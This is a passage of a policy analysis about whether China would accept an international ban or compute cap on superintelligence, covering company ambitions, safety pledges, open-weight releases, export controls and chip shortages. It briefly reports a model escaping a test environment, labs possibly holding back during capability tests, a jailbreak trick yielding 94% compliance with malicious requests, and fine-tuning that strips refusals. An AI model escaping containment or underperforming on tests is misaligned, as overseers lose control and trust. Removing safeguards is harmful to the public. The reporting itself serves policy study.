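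This way of spending gives companies a lot of influence over what China builds. Sun says the state makes it profitable for companies to follow its priorities but does not direct them to build particular models. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out that the new plan will also give leading companies more say over the technical approach of state-funded projects. A company that wants superintelligence could therefore pursue it with state help even if the state had never adopted that goal.

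### What the companies say they are building

Alibaba has the most explicit ambitions. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, and Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has an English transcript. Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning, because AI would go on to artificial superintelligence. He described three stages:

1. AI learns from human writing and acquires general abilities.
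2. AI acts, using tools to carry out goals that people set. Wu placed the present here.
3. AI improves itself. It learns from raw data about the physical world, builds its own training infrastructure and upgrades its own architecture, until it surpasses people.

The last stage is recursive self-improvement. Wu welcomed it, although the *Qiushi* article of November 2026 treated this kind of process as a threat. He compared passing this point to pressing an accelerator, and said he was optimistic about how people and superintelligence would live together. He did not discuss what would happen if people lost control of it.

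In his speech, Wu also described the 380 billion yuan investment, which the American Enterprise Institute cited against a moratorium, as a three-year plan for AI infrastructure. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reported it the same way. So the money would largely pay for data centres, which serve Alibaba's cloud customers as well as its own researchers. It comes to about $17 billion a year, or only some 4% of the $400 billion that Wu said the world had invested in AI over the previous year. Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has a commercial reason to predict that everybody will need much more of it.

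The speech was still unusual for a Chinese executive. According to afraw, technology bosses avoided grand visions for years after regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's affiliate, in 2020, until DeepSeek's success changed the mood. Zhang (2025) reports that Wu repeated his account of the road to superintelligence that November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Chinese authorities organise that conference, so they evidently did not mind him talking about superintelligence, but this does not show that they have adopted it as a goal.

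Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said publicly that he wants to create AGI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and took no outside investment in its first years, so he had less reason than Wu to exaggerate for customers or shareholders. But his company is small, and by Qian's estimate it had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

In July 2026 the Chinese outlet LatePost reported an internal letter from Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, announcing a "Touch High" plan to put AGI research ahead of short-term revenue. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. One of the plan's four priorities is "fully self-training", which The Standard explains as self-play, in which AI systems generate new knowledge by interacting with each other. This need not amount to Wu's third stage,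 because people could still design such a system and decide when to train it. It would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, because people would no longer need to supply the training material.

Another priority is "extreme safety governance". TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) adds that the letter singled out research into the logic behind models' decisions. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing in 2024. The Touch High plan would not necessarily cross the red line on self-improvement, because Zhipu's managers would be approving the work.

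Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has presented its work more modestly. Zheng and Liao's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a 'Long-Term Game'* reports that its chief AI scientist, the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu, used that phrase in June 2026 to answer critics who thought the company had been slow. Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026) translates his conversation with a Tencent executive at the same event, which was about putting AI to work for customers. Because the event was a product launch, the conversation is a poor guide to what he expects the technology to become. Five months earlier, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports, he had spoken alongside Tang and the heads of Moonshot AI and Alibaba's model team at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next. AGI is clearly a normal subject among the people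 who run China's laboratories, whatever the planners mean by the word.

### What the companies have promised on safety

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories promised to publish the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments are voluntary and the companies set their own thresholds, but they are the closest these Chinese developers have come to publicly promising to stop developing or deploying a dangerous model.

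The first signatories had agreed to publish their thresholds by the Paris summit of February 2025. At the end of that year, METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, listed twelve companies that had published such frameworks, none of them Chinese.

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments drafted by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about risks, but not to set risk thresholds or halt development.

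The most specific Chinese thresholds come from a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under the framework, developers should suspend deployment, development or both for any model in the red zone. No model reached the red zone in the accompanying tests, which covered self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, two of the abilities most relevant to superintelligence. Other Chinese developers have no obligation to use the framework, but it shows that Chinese researchers can propose a stopping rule in public.

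The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban on superintelligence, publishes an index in which experts grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025, the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba a D minus. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best score, a C plus. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. The index relies heavily on published documents, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage because they publish less about their internal policies.

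Tests of the models avoid that problem. A US government testing centre reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The testers work for a rival government, but their finding suggests that DeepSeek had not put much effort into keeping its December 2024 promise.

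Few of China's laboratories have published rules for when a developer must stop, so if Beijing agreed to an international limit, its officials would have to write most of those rules. Some companies may have unpublished thresholds, and companies may not follow the ones they have.

### Is China racing?

Many analysts of the plans conclude that Beijing is prioritizing AI applications. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology to spread through the economy and does not focus only on the frontier. Costigan thinks officials consider AGI worth researching but do not want to stake the country's future on it. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, sees self-reliance and diffusion in the plans, along with "a lot of hype".

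Those who think China is racing, or soon will be, point to the companies, state funding and the army. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the five-year plan prioritises the armed forces' move to "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI and autonomous systems. The War on the Rocks article lists what armies want from AI, including faster intelligence analysis, better targeting and machines that manoeuvre by themselves. None of these requires superintelligence, but the article also argues that great powers will hesitate to restrict AI development at all because nobody knows what military advantages it may bring. A general with no plan to build superintelligence could still advise against a ban for that reason.

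Aschenbrenner's version of the argument allows that China's leaders had not yet adopted the goal in 2024. He predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, that "once the CCP wakes up to AGI" it would have a clear path to competing. A government's priorities can change quickly, and since then DeepSeek has shown that Chinese companies can come close to the frontier, *Qiushi* has printed a warning about an intelligence explosion, and AGI may have entered the five-year plan. But there is no public sign that the state is racing to build AGI, such as a single national project with first claim on the country's best chips and researchers. The plan's computing policy is mostly about pooling scattered data centres and cutting waste, according to Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China. A secret project might not appear in public plans, although its chips and electricity would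 be harder to hide.

The published evidence therefore favours the view that the state aims to apply AI, but that does not describe the goals of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu. Beijing has not had to choose between its goals and theirs, because it benefits from the models these companies produce while pursuing their own, though an international limit would force it to choose.

### What each reading predicts about a ban

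How much Beijing would give up depends on where a treaty drew the line.

| Limit | If Beijing mainly wants applications | If Beijing wants superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on building superintelligence, with no other restriction | Costs almost nothing | Means abandoning a main goal, though a vague definition would leave room to continue |
| Ban on AI that improves itself | Slows some research, and companies such as Alibaba would object | Closes the route that Wu described |
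| Cap on the computing power of any training run | Costs little if the cap is high and a lot if it is low | Slows or blocks the goal directly |

If China's state plans aim mainly at applying AI, Beijing would find it easier to renounce superintelligence by name than to accept a low cap on training, even though a ban is the strongest commitment. The large general-purpose models that AI Plus would spread through factories and hospitals are also the ones that companies are trying to develop into AGI. Chinese officials could easily see a treaty restricting these models as an attack on China's industry.

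A promise that requires China to give up little is weak evidence of commitment, and it might not last. If a Chinese laboratory came close to superintelligence after Beijing had signed, keeping the promise would mean giving up much more. Inspections would matter most at that point, so it would be a mistake to leave them out because China did not seem interested in superintelligence at the start.

The leaders' beliefs about what is possible may matter more than their plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they value getting superintelligence first at 100 points and count an American victory as a loss of 100. If they think superintelligence is impossible, racing and a joint ban matter to them only through their effects on ordinary AI. If they think the United States has a 50% chance of getting it first and China 10%, racing is worth minus 40 points and a joint ban that holds is worth zero,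 so they should want the ban. They would prefer racing only if they thought China was more likely to win than the United States.

These numbers don't account for the danger of losing control, which would make a ban more attractive, or the chance of American cheating, which would make it less attractive. They also leave out the possibility that a lagging country could improve its odds by cutting corners on safety, which is why Roussel and colleagues find such a country harder to restrain. Still, a government could take superintelligence seriously and want a ban because it expected to lose.

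China's regulatory habits are an obstacle to a ban on superintelligence even if Beijing isn't racing to build it. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, finds that the five-year plan takes an approach called "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. She says this tolerance helped China's internet economy grow. A ban on superintelligence would have to come before any harm had occurred to trigger it.

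## What China's open-weight model releases show

China's regulators tend to wait for harm before stepping in, which makes their job harder when a company releases an open-weight model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the model, cut off a user or withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, the trained parameters that determine the model's answers, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. Taking the file down later doesn't remove the copies. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, point out that once people have modified the weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went.

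Users can also remove the safeguards, as Baker McKenzie's *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape* warns. A model usually refuses to help with a cyberattack because its developer trained it to refuse, and someone with the weights can train it further until it complies.

A treaty against superintelligence could allow companies to publish today's models, but publication would make the treaty harder to enforce. If governments capped the size of training runs and a Chinese company published a model trained just under the cap, developers everywhere, including in countries that had not signed, could build on it with far less computing power than they would need to start from nothing. Cost is some protection, because the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Publication also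 helps a treaty by letting foreign scientists test a model without Beijing's permission, though they can't test stronger models that the company hasn't published.

### The record since DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Within weeks Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were giving away powerful models too, as Yoon described in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*. Baidu had kept its models closed until then. The table lists the main releases since then, along with strong models that Alibaba withheld.

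| Date | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | Published |
| September 2025 | Qwen 3 Max | Alibaba | Withheld |
| April 2026 | V4 | DeepSeek | Published |
| By April 2026 | Strongest Qwen 3.6 model | Alibaba | Withheld |
| By early July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Published |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Published on 27 July, 11 days after launch |
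| By mid-August 2026 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | Published |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Published after security reviews |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Published |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Withheld |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | Published |

ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing weights. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish the weights in full and managers who cared more about the money from selling access.

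The terms have also become less generous. Moonshot, and then Alibaba with Qwen 3.8, asked outside companies that sell access to their models to share the revenue. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters and is available only through Alibaba's own services. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba published a smaller related model designed to run on customers' own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Going by its name, the smaller model has 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as Qwen4-Max.

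### How close the models are to the frontier

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they compare different things. In late 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It also estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Some leading open-weight models in that period, such as Meta's Llama, were American, which may explain part of the difference. In July 2026 The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* still put the gap at about seven months.

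Epoch compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked only at cyber tasks, and in July 2026 it estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on them. The estimate helps judge how soon hackers might get abilities that American companies now restrict, but it does not cover biology or AI research, which matter more for superintelligence.

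In August, Webster gave a newer, rougher figure, putting the Silicon Valley consensus on China's lag at "roughly six months". But Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May that a shortage of computing power left China two years behind.

Results from November suggest a smaller gap in coding. Stan cites charts in which Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding test, slightly above the 74.2 of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. On a second test, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 to Opus's 59.6, but Kimi K3.1 beat both with 67.2. Alibaba published these charts itself and could have chosen tests on which its model does well, so they are weaker evidence than Epoch's index.

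None of these figures shows how quickly China would advance if American companies stopped. A gap in months measures the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it, and Chinese laboratories may move quickly partly because they have American models to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese laboratories of "distillation", or training models on the outputs of stronger ones. If the accusation is true, an American pause would slow Chinese laboratories too, though nobody knows by how much.

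Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, but popularity does not measure the gap. Qian counts the use of open-weight models among the things people mistake for progress at the frontier.

### Four explanations for publishing

The simplest explanation is that companies trailing the leaders give their models away to win users. Zhipu's flagship was closed in 2024, and its product director, Li Zixuan, says the success of R1 changed the company leadership's mind. He thought publishing would make Zhipu famous and that some of the new users would then pay for its services. He also thought American customers would not trust a Chinese company's servers with their data, so publishing was the only way into that market. Alibaba and ByteDance need this strategy less, and they are the companies that withhold models.

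If governments proposed binding limits, a company with this motive would want a cap on training that stopped its American rivals from pulling further ahead. It would resist a ban on publishing model weights, because it relies on open releases to enter foreign markets. But a company's commercial strategy is weak evidence of what China's government wants.

A shortage of chips is a second reason to publish model weights. Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve large numbers of customers while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets customers supply the hardware. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. Alibaba fits this explanation too, since its cloud business can serve more customers itself. But the shortage cannot fully explain publication, because Zhipu also had few chips in 2024 and kept its flagship model closed.

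If this explanation is right, companies would publish less as chips became plentiful, with or without a treaty. In any talks on limits, Beijing would probably ask for access to chips and might fairly readily give up open releases in return.

Officials advertise influence in developing countries more than any other motive. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help poorer countries catch up in AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt China's models will also "naturally accept" its technical standards and rules. Cheung and Wang quote him calling this "using technology to carry rules".

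A government that releases models to gain influence would object to any treaty that stopped it from sharing them, and might ask for an exemption for developing countries. These demands need not prevent a cap on the most powerful systems, because few users in poorer countries can afford the hardware for a model like Kimi K3, and smaller models would serve them better. The hope of influence therefore explains the smaller releases better than those near the frontier, which matter most for a treaty.

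The last explanation is state policy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report by a US congressional commission, finds that China has gone "all in" on open-source AI. There is plenty of evidence of official encouragement but little sign of an order. ByteDance has kept its best models closed without any reported penalty, and Alibaba has changed course several times. The policy is better described as permitting and encouraging open releases.

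If Chinese companies release model weights with Beijing's permission, Beijing could withdraw it. Webster writes that the government "certainly has the ability" to stop companies from releasing weights. It could therefore comply with a treaty restricting publication, provided that it acted before a release. Its inaction is also informative, because officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not.

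These motives can all operate at once. The evidence is strongest for the first two, because they explain why some companies publish their models and others don't.

### Official encouragement

WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025) lists an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative among the results of the July 2025 Shanghai conference. A year later, on the day Xi spoke there, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI, covering eight areas that include data, computing power and open-source development. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the plan encourages countries to build open-source communities together in an "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed" ecosystem.

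Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Many people took the remark as an endorsement of publishing the most powerful models because Kimi K3 had launched the day before. Webster disagrees because Xi's phrase, "open source and openness", goes back to the 2017 development plan, whose drafters were thinking of shared software, not language models. The speech also had a section on safety, so Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

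A May 2026 report in *Qiushi* gave an economic reason for openness. It called open source a way to "concentrate collective force" by spreading costs among participants, according to the newsletter China Policy.

### The debate about restricting releases

Chinese lawyers were discussing restrictions before the government proposed any. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of rules. Developers would file ordinary open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, proposed barring publication of any model that could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

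In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that officials also suggested treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. The discussion was partly about misuse and partly about keeping valuable technology from a rival, and these aims are hard to separate in everything that followed.

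On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. It would ban the export of AI systems that write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government networks. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, of any model that met one of three tests:

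- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimated that no published Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed the second threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking test is much vaguer, since a model could qualify by being widely used or cheap to train.

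The draft contains exceptions that could allow open releases to continue. In a Q&A published with it, the Commerce Ministry said that companies releasing technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences, in most cases as soon as they applied. Anything already public would be exempt. A company might therefore face a full licence review to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, but would get near-automatic approval to release the same model to everyone. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, cautions that the ministry has not released all the details of this route. The exception covers only licensed technologies, not banned ones.

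The ministry said the controls would keep AI "always under human control", and that China wanted to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control. The ministry was using Xi's language to justify a legal restriction, and none of the earlier texts had cited loss of control for that purpose. But the ministry's example of AI technology was software that people could use for attacks. The draft regulates exports and does not restrict what companies train in China.

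The FLOP threshold might still interest people who want a treaty, because a cap would need an agreed unit. A Chinese ministry has now proposed measuring training runs as American officials have done, with the same threshold that the Biden administration used in 2023 and that California has since put into law. The Chinese draft uses the threshold only to decide who needs an export licence.

One part of the draft took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk thinks a question on the registration form about exports without a contract may be aimed at open releases. If so, officials would learn about a powerful model before its publication, when they could still stop it. In early December, after the consultation had closed, law firms still described the main rules as a proposal.

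Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot already have weaker offensive hacking abilities and better defensive ones. When training Qwen4-Max, for example, Alibaba removed data that would improve attack skills. Leaving dangerous material out of training protects a published model better than teaching it to refuse, because users can remove refusals more easily than they can restore a missing ability. The proposed ban may also be why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights, though it had withheld flagships before the ban was drafted.

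### Low concern, or no interest in limits?

The releases suggest that Beijing has not been very worried about misuse. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. If the Chinese government thought such models could cause a catastrophe, it would probably have blocked their release.

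Officials could have sensible reasons for this lack of concern. Webster thinks they are confident that dissidents could not use a published model to organise, because China's platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that only the United States has enough computing power to use the largest models in a way that would threaten China, and it already has stronger ones. Chinese experts have also told Webster that American companies will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, giving Beijing time to block its own companies' next releases. Blocking releases would not help if the danger came from an American system that nobody could control, or from a Chinese model that had already been released.

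The releases are much weaker evidence about whether China would accept limits. Kimi K3's release would be acceptable both to a government that opposed every limit and to one that wanted a ban on superintelligence but considered this model harmless, so it should barely change an observer's estimate.

China's open-weight releases count against the idea that it is secretly racing for a decisive lead, because a country trying to get ahead of the United States would not normally hand it the results. This evidence is limited, since a follower loses little by publishing a model that its rival has already surpassed. It would be much stronger if a Chinese company took a clear lead and Beijing still let it publish its models.

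The October draft suggests that Beijing has begun to think of these models as assets to protect. A commentary on HK01 welcomed the draft as the first clear statement that leading AI technology is a strategic asset of the state. That would be a mixed development for a treaty. Officials who review exports would learn more about what their companies are building and get used to restricting it on security grounds. But inspectors checking a cap on training would need access to the laboratories that hold this technology, which the ministry is now drafting rules to keep in the country.

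## China's shortage of computing power and its interest in a cap

A cap on training would limit how much computing power developers could use, and China has far less of it than the United States. This shortage may give Beijing a reason to want a cap, because American companies would reach the limit first. The strength of that reason depends on how large the shortage is, how long it lasts and what exactly a treaty restricts.

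### How far behind China is

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share at 15% in March 2025, but it covered only AI supercomputers.

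Smuggling explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Analysts measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Because Epoch's range is so wide, outsiders know China's total only to within a factor of nearly two.

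China's largest clusters are also small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on how much power the buildings could use, which Cottier and Bye worked out by counting cooling towers in satellite images. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Huawei campus.

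Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, can't make up the difference soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used memory from South Korea and processors made in Taiwan, and Epoch assumes the stockpile of foreign parts runs out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

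Chinese chips also come with worse software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI calls it bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. They can still train on domestic chips at extra cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a food-delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had dropped plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home. This casts doubt on a Huawei executive's 2025 statement that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*).

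### Export controls, and the chips Beijing turned away

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips for Chinese customers that fell just under the limits, and a year later the bureau rewrote the rule to cover them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 the bureau tightened the equipment controls and extended them to high-bandwidth memory, which is why memory supply now limits Huawei.

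The Trump administration first tightened the controls further, then partly reversed itself. In November 2025 it refused to let Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its flagship chip, as Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) recounts. A month later Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the older H200. The bureau put this into effect in January 2026 by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a limit on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. The Institute for Progress estimated that up to a million chips could go to China under the rule.

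Few of them arrived, because Beijing imposed limits of its own. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By November, about 600,000 were stored in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each (Head Topics' *About 600,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips stored in Hong Kong*, which carries a Reuters report). Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why.

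Beijing's reasons seem to be fear of depending on American technology, worries about cybersecurity, and a wish to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips to run models and save the H200s for training. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency.

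Beijing's decision to keep the chips out is one of the more informative things it has done, because it gave up so much computing power. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent under the American rules, so the chips in Hong Kong represent roughly two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026, or seven times the computing power at Horinger. The price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland's unofficial market had also roughly tripled in a year, to more than six million yuan (about $900,000). A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years and meant to get there first would have let the chips in. Beijing may have feared hidden back doors or hoped to get Blackwells by holding out, but those reasons would matter less to a government in that much of a hurry. The decision suggests that Beijing is planning for a contest of ten years or more.

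Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The bureau used to advise that its controls did not cover this, because providing computing power was a service. On 15 November 2026 it announced a rule on remote access that closes most of this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s, which is less than 1% of Horinger. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres, because the threshold applies to them together.

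The rule took effect on 19 November. Operators that already rent out more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the rule also covers training a model for a Chinese company (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)). Separately, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau regards as smuggling risks. The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier asked Congress to give it this power by law, apparently because it thought it needed one.

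Even with smuggling, US controls limit how much compute China can have. Beijing would therefore be comparing a joint cap with an existing one that applies only to China.

### Why the side that is behind might want a cap

A cap on training compute set at the leading company's current level would stop the leader but let a follower catch up. Suppose the leader's largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the follower's used 5 × 10^25, and both increase their largest runs fivefold every year. That is about how fast the largest runs have grown since 2020, according to Epoch figures cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. The follower would reach 5 × 10^26 after 1.4 years, matching the capped leader. Without a cap, the leader would be at 5 × 10^27 by then, still ten times ahead.

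If training is instead capped at 5 × 10^26, the leader can't train anything bigger than it already has, and the follower catches up in log(10)/log(5) years, or about 1.4. A cap at 5 × 10^25 stops both from scaling up immediately, but the leader keeps the models it has already trained, so the follower stays a factor of ten behind for as long as the treaty lasts. A cap can therefore help or hurt the follower, depending on where it is set.

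The follower's growth rate matters as much. The table also includes a middle cap and a follower that can only double the size of its training runs each year because it is short of chips.

| Cap on a single run | Follower grows fivefold a year | Follower doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| None, leader grows fivefold | Stays tenfold behind | Falls behind by a further factor of 2.5 every year |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Draws level in 1.4 years | Draws level in 3.3 years |
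| 10^26 FLOP | Stops after 5 months, fivefold behind | Stops after a year, fivefold behind |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Stops at once, tenfold behind | Stops at once, tenfold behind |

The starting gap is roughly realistic. ChinaTalk estimated that the largest published Chinese model had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, reaching 5 × 10^26 would take two years. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China*, an investor's commentary, that the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to one.

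China may also have the hardware for such a run already. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* rates the campus at 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. At a third of that speed, a training run would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 109 days. Huawei's software may not achieve a third, and higher-precision arithmetic would take about twice as long, but the run looks feasible. Colossus 2 would need about eight days at the same efficiency. China's shortage of computing power therefore mainly limits how many such runs it can do while also serving customers.

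A high cap helps answer the compliance objection mainly by delaying the temptation to cheat. Under a cap of 5 × 10^26, China could comply for the first year or more without changing its plans, because its own runs would not yet have reached the limit. It would also have something to lose by cheating, since an American withdrawal would put the United States back on its fivefold path. But compliance during that period would provide almost no evidence of what China would do once the cap began to constrain it.

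### When the cap is on something else

A treaty might limit chips instead of training runs, because inspectors can count chips. If it froze each country's stock at today's level, the United States would keep about seven times as much compute as China, by Epoch's figures. China would then be worse off than under any of the caps on training runs except the lowest. An equal ceiling per country would suit China better, but the United States is so far ahead that it would have to switch off most of its chips. Beijing also has reason to dislike limits on chips because its AI Plus programme, which aims to put AI in factories, hospitals and phones, needs chips to run models every day. A cap on training runs would not restrict those chips.

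A limit on capability would let the follower catch up sooner. Epoch measured an average lag of about seven months, much smaller than a tenfold difference in compute might suggest, partly because followers learn from what the leader has done. A follower that kept its pace would reach a ceiling set at the leader's present capability in roughly seven months, though it might take longer without new American models to learn from. Capability is hard to measure, however, because a laboratory could hold back during tests.

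A ban on superintelligence is also a cap on capability, though a very high one. Neither the United States nor China has reached it, so China could catch up while both remain below it. But whichever country was ahead when development stopped would be closer to superintelligence, and would reach it first if the treaty collapsed.

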